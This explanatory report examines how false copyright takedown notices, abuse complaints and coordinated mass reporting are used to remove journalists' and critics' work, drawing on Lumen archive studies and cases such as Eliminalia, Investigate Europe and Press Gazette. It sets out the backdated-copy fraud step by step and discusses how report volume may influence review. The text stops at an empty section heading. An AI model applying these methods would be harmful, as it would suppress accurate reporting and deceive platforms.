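# Automated abuse reports and takedown notices used to suppress critics

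## How does notice-and-takedown work, and why can a false notice succeed?

Notice-and-takedown is a system in which an online service removes material after receiving a complaint that it is unlawful, usually before any court has reviewed the complaint. The best-known version is Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (the DMCA), which sets out how a copyright owner can ask a web host, video platform or search engine to remove something, and how the person who posted it can ask for it to be restored. Because many of the largest services are American, the procedure also affects reporters outside the United States, in places such as London and Managua.

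Notice-and-takedown is best known for removing pirated films and music, but it can also remove an accurate news report if someone sends a notice falsely claiming that the report is a stolen copy. A false notice is any complaint whose central claim is untrue, whether the sender lied or made a mistake.

### Why the system exists

An American court can order a wilful infringer to pay up to $150,000 for each work infringed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). In the 1990s it was unclear when a website was liable for its users' uploads. Copyright owners feared mass copying, and technology companies feared being sued. Congress offered the companies a safe harbor, which protects a service from liability if it acts promptly on valid notices and meets some other conditions. The service does not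 have to monitor its own pages for infringement. An earlier paper, the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, describes this as a "grand bargain" between the two industries.

Notice-and-takedown also benefits ordinary people. A photographer who finds her picture on a stranger's shop page can send a notice herself, without hiring a lawyer or registering the copyright, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains. Otherwise she would have to bring a federal lawsuit or, for disputes of up to $30,000, a claim before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims forum that either side can decline to use. *The Rise of Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) lists a cheap and fairly quick way to settle such claims among the system's purposes. The system also gave users places to publish. EFF, a US digital-rights group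 that has long criticised abuse of the system, still credits it with making social media and much else possible. Without it, EFF argues, the film industry could have vetoed any service that might carry a copyrighted clip.

Many copyright owners think the bargain favours the platforms. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026), an article in the British trade magazine Press Gazette, quotes the publishing executive Dominic Young, who complains that owners must "proactively police the entire internet" and get no compensation when they find a copy. Any change that makes false notices harder to send will also make true ones harder to send, and people like the photographer will be affected first.

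### One notice, from sending to restoration

Suppose a reporter uploads a video about a company to a video platform, and the company wants it gone. It writes to the agent whom the platform has designated to receive notices. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, an effective notice contains, in substance:

1. the signature of someone with authority to act for the copyright owner;
2. the name of the copyrighted work, or a representative list if there are several on one site;
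3. the material to remove, with enough information for the service to find it;
4. contact details for the sender;
5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, nor the owner's agent, nor the law permits the use;
6. an assurance that the notice is accurate, together with an oath, on pain of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

The oath in the last item covers only the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner. A company that owns ten seconds of footage in the reporter's video can truthfully swear to that authority, and it doesn't commit perjury if it is wrong about infringement. Section 512 lets victims sue over a knowing misrepresentation, but EFF considers the standard that some courts apply very hard to meet.

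The statute does not require a notice to include any evidence, such as proof of identity or ownership, so a complete notice from a liar can look identical to one from the owner.

If a notice lacks some required items but identifies the work, the material and a way to reach the sender, the platform has to make some effort to get the rest. Once it has a complete notice, it must "act expeditiously" to remove the video if it wants to keep its safe harbor for that material. The law sets no number of hours, and the U.S. Copyright Office expects large services to act faster than small ones. A platform may refuse a notice and give up that protection without automatically becoming liable. But hosts ordinarily remove the material first and don't judge the claim, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Responding to a DMCA Takedown Notice Targeting Your Content*. YouTube and Google Search are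 partial exceptions, since both review requests and reject some.

The platform must then promptly tell the reporter what it has done. She can let the matter drop or send a counter-notice, which is a formal request to restore the video. She must sign it, identify the video and where it appeared, and give her name, address and telephone number. She must also agree to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, even if she lives abroad, and to accept legal papers from the company that sent the notice. Finally, she must state under penalty of perjury that she believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification, although the company never had to swear to its own view of the dispute.

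The platform forwards the counter-notice to the company. It must restore the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the company first notifies the platform that it has filed a lawsuit. Under YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, the claimant has 10 US business days to submit evidence of a lawsuit that seeks to stop the alleged infringement; a suit for damages alone is not enough. If the uploader is based in the United States, a claim before the Copyright Claims Board also counts.

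A counter-notice protects a target who can hold out, because the sender must then sue or back down, and a sender who invented the claim has good reason to stay out of court.

A search engine responds to a takedown notice by delisting the page, which removes it from search results but leaves it online. The duties to notify and restore in the U.S. Code cover only material that a service stores for one of its own subscribers. A news site is not a subscriber of Google Search in this sense, so Google can delist an article in good faith without telling the publisher and still keep its legal protection.

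### Strikes

A single removal can also count towards the loss of an account. To keep the safe harbor, a service must have and reasonably carry out a policy of terminating "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances. The statute doesn't define the phrase, but the U.S. Copyright Office reads it to include people who have repeatedly had material removed because of notices, even if no court has found that they infringed.

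Platforms put this into practice with strikes. Under YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, a valid removal request produces a strike that expires after 90 days, though a first-time recipient must also complete a short online copyright course. YouTube can terminate an account with three active strikes, along with any associated channels. Termination removes every video on the account and bars the user from opening new channels. Channels in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme get seven extra days to respond. A counter-notice can hold off termination if YouTube forwards it to the claimant and it brings the number of active strikes below three.

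Three accepted notices against three of a critic's videos within three months can threaten years of work, including hundreds of videos that nobody has complained about.

### Who pays when the decision is wrong

A service that receives a notice faces more legal risk from leaving infringing material up than from removing lawful material. If it leaves infringing material up, it may lose the safe harbor and face a damages claim. If it removes material in good faith, section 512 shields it from any claim over the removal, even if the material later proves to be lawful. For hosted material, the shield depends on notifying the user and honouring a counter-notice, which takes little effort. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) argues that this arrangement all but invites abuse, though it concedes that Google rejects notices far more readily than most companies. Copyright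 Evidence's *Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017a)*, a summary of research on how services handle notices, records that services themselves saw more risk in non-compliance than in taking down lawful content.

The sender of a false notice risks little, because sending it is free and the name on it may be fake. Platforms that require senders to have accounts have some deterrent, because they can terminate those accounts. YouTube terminates tens of thousands of accounts a year for abusing its copyright tools, according to its page *What is a copyright strike?* That will worry a studio or an established creator more than someone who made an account just to send false notices.

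Most of the burden falls on the target, who may have to reveal their identity to contest a notice. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* requires a full legal name and a physical address, and YouTube passes the counter-notice on to the claimant. Users who have an attorney can have the attorney file instead. Someone who writes anonymously about a violent employer or an authoritarian government may reasonably decide that restoring a video is not worth the risk of being identified. The statute also lets a copyright owner ask a court clerk for a subpoena that compels the service to identify the poster. Services in the research that Copyright Evidence summarises said that users rarely send counter-notices. These burdens may help explain why, though the summary does not test that explanation.

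A false notice also does harm through delay, even if the copyright claim ultimately fails. In spring 2026 Press Gazette published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys news sites and fills them with gambling links. Within days Google removed the story from its results after an anonymous sender falsely claimed that it copied an article in The Verge. A second critical story disappeared in June. Waugh reports that Google reinstated both after a few days but had not notified Press Gazette of either removal; people in the search-optimisation trade noticed that the stories were missing. Even a few days matter because a news story usually finds most of its readers in its first week, and other outlets have moved on by the time it returns.

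The problem is worse before an election because the date is fixed. Suppose a platform removes a campaign video on October 20, 2026, and receives the uploader's counter-notice the same day. Under the statutory timetable, the platform would restore the video ten to fourteen business days later, between November 3, the day of the US midterms, and November 9. A platform that recognises the notice as bogus can reject it or restore the video early at its own risk, but one that follows the timetable will keep the video offline for the final two weeks of the campaign.

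### Whether the threat behind the system still holds

Notice-and-takedown depends on services fearing copyright suits, and in March 2026 the US Supreme Court reduced that threat. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, it threw out a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated infringement notices. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but warned that internet providers now had little reason to comply with the DMCA. Mass Law Blog's *Why Bother With the DMCA?* (2026) goes further and argues that every online provider may now ignore notices, as long as it does not encourage piracy.

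That probably overstates the change for the services that matter to journalists. Cox sold internet connections, whereas a company that hosts videos may still be liable under a separate doctrine if it profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) expected reputable marketplaces to keep acting on notices. One early ruling supports that expectation. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer's claim that Twitter ignored more than 100 of his notices, which a federal court in California allowed to proceed after *Cox*. The court had to assume that his allegations were true, so the ruling settles little, but a careful platform would not take it as permission to ignore notices.

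Removing lawful material is also as safe for a service after *Cox* as it was before. Google delisted both Press Gazette stories after the ruling. Congress may yet revise the rules. Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) describes a June hearing at which members and witnesses called for updating the DMCA, mostly to address foreign piracy sites.

### Lies, errors and grudges

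People who write about "bogus" notices often lump together three things that call for different remedies.

The simplest kind of false notice is a lie, in which the sender claims to own a work they don't own, or says it was copied when they know it wasn't. The notice against the Clickout investigation looks like one, since the two articles shared only a broad subject.

Some false notices are careless errors. A copyright owner's software may match a film's title and flag a review along with the pirated copies, or an employee may paste the wrong address. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017) reports surprisingly high shares of questionable notices, with mistakes by both automated systems and people. Google Search alone processed over five billion removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, so even a low error rate would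 affect many lawful pages. A mistaken notice removes a critic's page just as a dishonest one does, but better matching and quick correction would solve this problem.

Some notices come from people who do own the copyright and use it to punish criticism. In Nicaragua, news outlets received notices for publishing speeches by President Daniel Ortega, on the ground that they did not own the recordings. The videos were eventually restored. The ownership claim in such a case may be true, and the dispute is about fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. Fair use depends on four factors, including how much the critic took and how the copying affects the market for the original, and reasonable lawyers disagree about the results. Sometimes the critic has infringed, and the notice is valid whatever the owner's motive.

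Checking senders' identities would stop many people who falsely claim to own a work, but not a real owner who wants to silence a critic. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube counts a web-form request as abuse when its reviewers think the sender is falsely claiming ownership, for instance by posing as a celebrity. A real owner's request falls outside that definition, even if its purpose is to silence a critic.

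### Other ways to get material removed

Copyright complaints have the most detailed rules, but a determined complainant has other options, such as reporting a post for breaking the platform's own rules. YouTube's reviewers check a flagged video against all of the platform's rules, whatever reason the person flagging it gave, according to the video-removal pages of Google's *Transparency Report*. These complaints can lead to strikes that are separate from copyright strikes, and YouTube may permanently remove a channel that collects three of them within 90 days.

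An abuse complaint goes to a web host, domain registrar or network operator and alleges that a customer is breaking the law or the company's terms. Such a complaint can put a whole site at risk instead of one page. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other people's websites, reports twice a year on the complaints and legal requests it receives, according to its *Innovating to address streaming abuse*.

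Official orders come from courts, police or other authorities. A service may face penalties for ignoring a genuine one, which gives forgers a reason to imitate such orders.

Privacy and intimate-image requests are for people who object to material for reasons other than copyright. Someone who appears in a photograph but did not take it usually holds no copyright in it and cannot send a DMCA notice. The U.S. Copyright Office directs these people to state privacy and revenge-porn laws, the website's own procedure, or other options. A slow or sceptical response to their requests can cause them serious harm.

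## How are false copyright notices used against journalists and critics?

A copyright notice has to identify a work that the target supposedly copied. Someone who wants to remove an accurate news report from Google's results usually doesn't own such a work, so they have to find or fake one.

### The backdated copy

The best-documented method is the backdated copy, which is a copy of a real article published under an earlier false date so that the real article looks like the theft. Shreya Tewari described it in 2022, when she was a research fellow at Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In her account, which Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) quotes at length, the sender:

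1. copies the unwelcome article onto another website;
2. gives the copy a date before the real article appeared;
3. sends a notice that presents the copy as the original and asks for the removal of the real article;
4. deletes the copy after sending the notice.

The copy has to go because it contains the same embarrassing facts as the article.

A reviewer who opens both links sees the same text on two pages, with the earlier date on the page that the sender claims to own. Only the date is false, and a site's operator can enter any date. Often the copy is on a site made to look like a small news outlet, and the notice comes from someone who claims to be its reporter. Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026) quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the University of Toronto lab, as saying that review systems are geared towards accepting claims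 on "superficial evidence", which makes the trick "almost trivial".

Public records can often expose a backdated copy. Mostafa El Manzalawy, who studied the method for Lumen in 2017, examined a notice against the New York Daily News, which had published a story about a teen therapy programme on November 26, 2014. A site called Fox18 News Network carried the same story, dated one day earlier. Domain records suggest that the site's operator acquired the address only in August 2015, and the Internet Archive has no working copy of it as a news site before March 2016. The notice was sent that April. In El Manzalawy's sample, the copies were typically dated about a week before the real articles, but the senders had typically obtained their websites almost a year after those articles came out.

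False copyright notices can take down more than one article. In *Weaponizing DMCA's*, Masson describes a cryptocurrency critic who wrote on the newsletter platform Substack. A company calling itself UNFT News copied his articles and backdated the copies, and he lost his entire blog after repeated copyright strikes.

### Posing as the real author

A sender can also impersonate the journalist instead of forging a date. In March 2025 the reporting group Investigate Europe and its media partners linked the gambling firm Soft2bet to more than 100 blacklisted betting sites. *Frivolous Google copyright claims 'censor' Investigate Europe gambling exposé* (Peigné, 2025) reports that Google received more than 50 notices against the coverage over the following weeks. In 39 of them, the sender posed as Investigate Europe and accused the group's partners, or others who quoted the findings, of stealing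 the story.

Checking the dates doesn't help against this version, because the article named as the original may well be the older one. A reviewer would have to find out who sent the notice and whether the partner had permission to publish.

Google delisted the partners' articles in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia, but never the version on Investigate Europe's own site. Other senders in the same campaign used backdated copies on the blogging platform Tumblr and deleted them once the real articles had disappeared. The affected outlets got their articles restored by filing counter-notices, but more fake notices followed.

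Peigné could not identify the senders. Soft2bet, which denied wrongdoing over the original investigation, did not answer questions about the notices. Six days before the notice against the Estonian outlet Delfi, someone bought promotional content about Soft2bet on Delfi's site, so readers searching for Delfi's coverage of the company found the promotion instead of the investigation. The purchase is suggestive but doesn't connect Soft2bet to the notice, since companies with bad press often buy advertising. Google told Investigate Europe that it generally discloses who is behind such claims only to law enforcement.

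In a similar case, someone impersonating Anastasia Kirilenko, a reporter at the independent Russian outlet The Insider, asked Google to delist her 2018 investigation into Kremlin-linked crime figures and oil money in Monaco. The Insider's *Putin's bodyguard, high-ranking officials, and mafia bosses pose as journalists* confirms that Google removed some republished copies of the outlet's material. Proekt, another Russian investigative outlet, attributes the campaign to public-relations representatives of oligarchs and senior officials, whereas most investigations of false notices find only a made-up name.

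### What the Lumen archive shows

Most of what researchers know about the scale of false copyright notices comes from the Lumen database, because Google sends Lumen copies of the notices Google receives. Meta publishes no comparable index, as Waugh notes, so researchers can learn little from this work about Facebook or Instagram.

El Manzalawy's 2017 study identified 42 probably fraudulent notices against 52 web addresses. He found them by searching the archive for typical wording and the names of review sites, following up leads from press reports, and checking the history of websites that senders claimed as their own. Google had approved the removal of 16 of the addresses, or about 31%. The share removed at some point was higher, because the count leaves out pages that Google restored after publicity. The sample was small and picked by hand, so it can't show how often false notices succeed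 in general.

He also concluded that one company in Scottsdale, Arizona, probably sent most of them, since 10 of the 28 fake news sites were registered there. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the listed owner in the Fox18 case was "Registration Private", a placeholder that a domain-privacy service enters in place of a customer's name. Many unrelated sites share that service's address. His better evidence is that eleven notices on unrelated subjects had the same stray space before full stops and commas, which suggests a shared typing habit.

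In a 2022 study, Tewari traced almost 34,000 suspect notices to 30 named senders. Lumen had received the notices between June 2019 and January 2022. The notices targeted 550 domain names, most of which belonged to online news sites, and the articles generally concerned corruption, sexual harassment or other misconduct by the same group of people.

Lumen's *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet* adds 5,493 suspect notices, connected with a single website, to the more than 89,000 reported in two earlier posts. The material behind the additional notices all concerned one oligarch. The researcher read 500 of these notices at random, and all of them involved allegations of crime. She also suspected that some of the supposedly genuine articles under attack were plants, set up as part of the same effort to remove one real story. If so, the number of notices greatly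 overstates the number of real articles that somebody tried to suppress.

In 2024 Hewson Duffy, an intern at the Berkman Klein Center, found almost 60,000 takedown requests about one Russian Olympian. Lumen's *Takedowns* explains how he recognised a campaign. The senders used nine stock descriptions, which all first appeared in the archive on February 14, 2024. Each description turned up in between 7,100 and 7,400 notices. One supposed person sent 14 notices in one day from 13 jurisdictions, including Moldova, Nicaragua and Western Sahara, and several senders claimed to have written the same article. Duffy suspected a simple bot, but said cheap human labour could have produced the same pattern. He didn't know who was behind it. People can also use fraudulent notices against lies about themselves, and Duffy left open whether the articles were sound journalism, a smear campaign or some of each.

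Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, came to the archive as a target. In late 2023 he had criticised a public-relations firm on the website of his think tank, Tax Policy Associates. Two companies that he believes don't exist, one supposedly in the United Arab Emirates and the other in the United States, then told Google that he had copied the article from them. Both called his page "completely infringing", which struck him as an amateur's idea of legal language. He searched Lumen for the phrase and found 180 notices from senders with "Media Corporation" in their names, all with identical text. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) lists some of the targets, which include:

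- legal-press reports about a solicitor struck off for misleading a court;
- news stories about alleged sexual misconduct;
- pages of Texas court records;
- reviews of a financial professional.

The shared text is good evidence that the notices had a common author or were made with a common tool, but it doesn't show who commissioned them. Neidle thought it reasonably likely that the firm he had criticised commissioned the notices against him, and the firm didn't reply when he asked. He believed the solicitor and the solicitor's former and current law firms when they denied any involvement, although the solicitor had seemed an equally obvious suspect in his own case. Neidle got his own article restored with a counter-notice.

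None of these larger studies measures how often Google complied. Search Engine Journal's *Google's DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* repeats Lumen's caution that a notice in the archive doesn't prove that the claim was valid or that the platform acted on it. People in the search business sometimes talk as if about 1% of notices succeed. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that a business might send 1,000 claims and count it a win "if 10 stick". He was illustrating why people bother, and the number wasn't based on any measurement.

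The share of notices that Google rejects doesn't measure how many articles avoid removal. Senders often target the same page repeatedly, so a low success rate per notice could still mean a high removal rate per article. If each notice had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 notices against one article would have about a 63% chance of removing it at least once. Real reviews aren't independent, because a reviewer who recognises one fake may reject the rest.

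### Firms that sell removals

Many false notices come from the reputation management industry, so 30 senders who attack 550 domains are probably not each pursuing a private grudge. Much of the industry's work is lawful, such as publishing favourable material about a client or sending valid requests to remove private data, but some firms sell fraud under the same name.

Eliminalia, a Spanish company, is the best-documented example. In February 2023 a consortium of journalists coordinated by the non-profit Forbidden Stories published an investigation based on leaked company documents. According to Lumen, the documents showed that Eliminalia worked to hide information of public interest for clients including spyware companies and convicted criminals. Forbidden Stories' *The Gravediggers* puts the company's reported sales for 2020 and 2021 at roughly €2.7 million. One Mexican client paid more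 than €12,000 after asking it to remove 13 news articles and clean up three search terms connected with his family and business. His request relied on data-protection law, so copyright was only one of the methods used in this business.

The technical evidence comes from Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that hosts and protects independent media sites. It found that Eliminalia had registered about 300 domains for cloning news sites. The clones copied new stories automatically, in some cases several times an hour, but left out those that clients disliked. Qurium then searched Lumen for the domains. Its report *Dark Ops Undercovered* says that senders had used at least 16 of them in fake notices to Google, but the report's list repeats one domain and so names only 15. The searches found 92 complaints between May 2019 and March 2021, and the largest numbers were connected to Taiwan, Spain and Venezuela.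 The articles targeted by the complaints covered subjects such as business fraud, corruption, organised crime and deaths after surgery.

One target was a 2013 Radio Universidad de Chile article that listed doctors involved in torture under the Pinochet dictatorship. The supposed original was dated August 18, 2013, but it appeared on a domain that Eliminalia had registered in April 2019. Qurium also found that the company had registered copied articles with an online copyright-registration service before filing complaints about the originals. A registration certificate may persuade a reviewer, but it does not prove that the company wrote the article.

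About 72% of the complaints concerned articles that were still online when Qurium checked. Those complaints may still have succeeded, because they were sent to Google, which can remove an article from search results without taking it offline. On Blogspot, Google's own blogging service, 38% of the targeted sites had lost the content or become unreachable, though some owners may have closed their sites for other reasons.

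Investigators could link Eliminalia both to its paying clients and to the fake websites, which is rarely possible in other cases. In April 2024, someone filed a false notice against the Peruvian outlet Ojo Público over a story about alleged money laundering by a former party official. Qurium's *The "Delete Negative Links" Industry* used carelessly shared metadata to trace the notice to a company in India that uses fake identities. But proving who hired the company would take payment records, messages or a confession.

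Prices vary widely. Waugh found dozens of sellers on freelance marketplaces, some charging as little as €20 per request. *'I terminated this channel'* (2026), from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an international network of investigative journalists, describes an underground market in which people charge up to $5,000 to remove reporting from social media with fake copyright claims. A seller's advertisement is poor evidence that the method works, since someone who forges copyright claims may also lie to customers. A customer may never learn how the seller removed an article, or that it came back a week later.

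One recent target was Monitori, a Georgian outlet in OCCRP's network. Its whole YouTube channel disappeared in the summer of 2026 after copyright claims against three videos. One showed a collection of Hermès handbags belonging to a politician's wife.

### Press Gazette and Clickout Media

The notices against Press Gazette were much cruder than a backdated copy. The magazine published its investigation of Clickout Media on March 25, 2026. By March 30 the story no longer came up in Google even for its exact headline, according to Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*. The complaint had come through the "US Hub" of an unnamed private entity. The sender claimed to own the story's content and images, but named as the original a 2024 article in The Verge about Google's own measures against manipulative search practices. The Verge did not send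 the complaint. The sender also claimed to have tried several times to settle the matter amicably, which Techdirt says is as false as the rest of the complaint.

A similar notice removed a follow-up by the trade site Search Engine Land. Google restored both articles by March 31, according to PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns*. By then search consultants had complained publicly, and Press Gazette had asked Google for comment.

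In June, Press Gazette reported that Clickout Media had bought three British sports news sites and given them AI-generated reporters, whose stories were full of errors and fabrications. Google delisted that article too, after a sender called DRF Corp filed a copyright notice claiming it was copied from a month-old Reddit post. The post, which had since been deleted, was unrelated to the article. It was about casinos outside Gamstop, the British scheme that lets problem gamblers bar themselves from betting sites. Ponsford (2026) reported the removal on June 30 in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, and the article was back in Google's results by July 2.

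Google sent no notification, so nobody outside the company knows exactly how long the articles were missing. The March story was missing for at most six days, because it was back six days after publication. A reviewer who compared the two pages would have seen that both claims were false. Google defends its process in general terms but has not explained how these two notices got through.

The March and June notices share the same 22 consecutive words, which suggests one author or a common stock text. A stock text seems more likely, or at least possible, because the 2025 notice against Delfi began in nearly the same way. People who send false notices may copy their wording from each other or from the same seller.

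No one has established who was behind either notice, and neither Techdirt nor Press Gazette claims to know. Clickout Media had an obvious interest in removing the articles, as did anyone who earned money from the sites it had bought. Waugh found that DRF had filed more than 10,000 requests, though he allows that someone else may have been using its name. That number would fit a hired sender with many customers better than a single company with a grievance, but it doesn't prove either.

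Press Gazette recovered quickly, but it had advantages that most publishers lack. It could question Google's press office and write about the answer, and some of its readers monitor search results for a living. Helsinki Times (2026), an English-language newspaper in Finland, complained in October that false notices had kept its pages out of Google for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue. The missing pages included consumer guides as well as reporting, so a commercial rival would have had as much motive to file the notices as someone the paper had criticised.

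### Governments and people close to them

According to Waugh, the international digital-rights group Access Now says the governments of Nicaragua, Ecuador and Tanzania have used false copyright notices against journalists and activists.

Whoever films an official event can usually claim copyright in the recording, so the Nicaraguan notices over President Ortega's speeches needed no fake website. A journalist who wants to show what the president said may have no other footage to use. In a similar dispute in Massachusetts, a community broadcaster objected when Channel 781, a local news group, used the broadcaster's recordings of public meetings. Courtney Radsch, who directs a centre on media and digital governance at the Open Markets Institute in Washington, worked with two Nicaraguan journalists who had lost their archives to such notices, and she told Waugh that the state had targeted them.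 Few people besides the broadcaster or the government could plausibly claim to own official footage, which narrows the list of suspects.

Radsch mentioned reports that police officers in the United States use a related tactic, playing popular songs during arrests. The music can trigger a platform's copyright filter if a bystander uploads a video, or give someone grounds for a takedown notice later.

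In Equatorial Guinea, the connection to the state is less certain. BBC's *How fake copyright complaints are muzzling journalists* reports OCCRP's finding that false claims targeted at least five articles about Gabriel Mbaga Obiang Lima, the president's son, and a close associate. One of the articles had appeared in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. Diario Rombe, an investigative outlet that covers Equatorial Guinea, faced three claims in one month in early 2023, and journalists had to take articles down temporarily. According to Techdirt's *Copyright Fraud Deployed To Silence Journalists In Equatorial Guinea* (2023), OCCRP found that the complainant had used a false name. The powerful people covered in the articles had a motive, but the published evidence doesn't show that any of them ordered the notices.

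From March 2024, scores of false complaints hit Maltese news sites and blogs that had covered the fraudulent privatisation of three state hospitals. An inquiry that led to criminal charges against a former prime minister over the deal was about to end. Mallia (2025) found in *Whitewashing the web* that the complaints concerned articles about the former head of the company that had won the contract. One blog post drew at least five complaints in quick succession under different names, each accusing the blogger of plagiarising a different article. The timing and the choice of articles suggest a coordinated campaign by someone with an interest in the affair. Several people had such an interest, and Mallia does not say which of them, if any, was responsible.

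Facebook removed hundreds of posts by the Kazakh outlets Respublika and BASE between January and April 2026 after waves of false copyright and trademark complaints, according to *Fraudulent Copyright Claims Are Silencing Kazakh and Uzbek Journalists* (Zukas, 2026), an article on a VPN company's blog. The senders impersonated uninvolved journalists and companies, including the cosmetics group L'Oréal. The DMCA does not cover trademark complaints, so their targets cannot file a statutory counter-notice and depend on whatever appeal the platform offers.

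Fraudulent takedowns aren't new in Latin America, either. ARTICLE 19's *Access Denied* (2020), a guide for journalists, covers cases in Mexico, Brazil, Venezuela and Colombia. The free-expression organisation's office for Mexico and Central America wrote the guide because more and more journalists and activists were coming to it with such cases.

These cases show that the practice is widespread, but not what share of journalists it affects. The figure in circulation is a third of those who work in the global south or from exile. Waugh attributes it to other people's research that Radsch cited in a report for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. That report appears to be Radsch (2023), *Weaponizing Privacy and Copyright Law for Censorship*. Waugh doesn't name the original study or explain how its researchers chose the people they asked. A third would be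 unsurprising if they asked journalists who had already gone to a press-freedom group for help, but if they drew a random sample of reporters across dozens of countries, it would mean that false notices are among the most common forms of censorship in the world.

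## How do mass reports get critics' accounts restricted?

Reporting a post for breaking a platform's own rules is easier than sending a copyright notice because it takes only a few taps and requires no sworn statement. In mass reporting, people coordinate to file many such reports against one account or post to get it restricted. Targets cannot file a statutory counter-notice and can only appeal through the platform's own process.

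### From report to restriction

Procedures differ, but on a large platform a report usually goes through five steps:

1. The user picks a category, such as spam, threats or impersonation. According to Meta's *False news*, the answer helps the company send the report to the right place.
2. Software assesses the post. Platforms may feed user reports into their automated systems, as *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a paper on redesigning reporting systems, notes.
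3. A case that the software doesn't settle joins a queue for a human reviewer.
4. The platform closes the case or acts on it. Under Meta's *Taking down violating content*, the company removes the post and may also restrict or disable the account, depending on the rule broken and the user's earlier strikes.
5. The user can sometimes appeal, in which case Meta reviews the post again, according to Meta's *Appealed content*.

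Outsiders can see little of how reports lead to restrictions. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) used computer simulations to study how Reddit's moderators resolve reports, because observing them directly would have required invasive tracking tools.

*Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) gives the fullest public description of how Meta handles a reported account. It is the first ruling on a permanent ban by the Oversight Board, the body Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Meta looks at the account's name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. Strikes expire after a year, and most violations in posts more than 90 days old bring no strike. Meta disables an account that collects enough ordinary strikes or enough severe ones, and it can do so for a single violation that it considers egregious, such as a credible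 death threat.

Facebook can suspend an account for a limited period, but Meta told the Board that Instagram's only account penalty short of permanent disabling is a ban on live broadcasting. Many users never broadcast live, so the first account penalty they notice may be the permanent loss of their account.

The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who had lost accounts without understanding why. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't show how often this happens. The Board warned that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process reviews the decision again.

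### Whether the number of reports matters

Instagram tells users that the number of reports doesn't determine whether it removes something. Even if that is true, volume could still matter, because the statement covers only the final decision on a piece of content, not how soon somebody looks at it or what happens to the account in the meantime.

A platform that receives more reports than its staff can read has to rank them, and the number of reports per post is an obvious signal. It is useful because a video of a real assault will probably draw more reports than a dull advert. But it also lets a coordinated group bring a post to a reviewer who would otherwise never have opened it.

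Reporting many different posts also gives reviewers more chances to make a mistake. If reviewers wrongly remove 1% of the lawful posts they check, a group that gets 200 of a critic's lawful posts reviewed can expect about two wrongful removals, and possibly two strikes. Two hundred reports against a single post would achieve much less if the platform merged them into one case. Meta's 90-day rule limits the damage from reports against a critic's old posts, although Meta can still remove those posts.

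Some systems act on the number of reports alone, at least temporarily. Volunteer moderators on Reddit can set a tool to automatically remove a post once it receives a chosen number of reports, and the post stays down until a person restores it. If the largest platforms apply similar temporary limits, they have a reason to keep the details secret, because attackers could use them to learn how many reports to send.

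Meta (2021) announced that it would remove networks whose members mass-report an account or post to get it taken down incorrectly. This suggests that mass reporting can work, since Meta would have less need for such a rule if these campaigns always failed. But even failed campaigns waste reviewers' time, which is another reason to ban them.

Independent research hasn't settled the question. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study of people who flag content, quotes a participant whose friends and colleagues had lost accounts after hostile users all reported them for spam or some other invented reason. Another participant recalled trolls on Reddit who banded together to get people suspended. Yet some participants thought that flagging rarely leads to removal. In a survey for *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 respondents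 raised the risk of abuse and asked platforms to check that each flag comes from a human and isn't politically driven. Both studies record what users believe and remember, and neither compares similar posts that received different numbers of reports.

Outside researchers would find it hard to run an experiment responsibly, because they would have to file false reports and waste moderators' time. Platforms could answer the question from their own logs by comparing error rates for posts with few reports and posts with many.

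Appeal records provide only indirect evidence of mass reporting. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows how a platform can use successful appeals to calculate a minimum number of wrongful removals, allowing for reversals that were themselves mistaken. If users win 100 appeals, the platform made roughly 100 errors or more. The true number could be far higher because many people never appeal, and the calculation can't show how many errors began with a coordinated campaign.

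### China's "cyber special operations"

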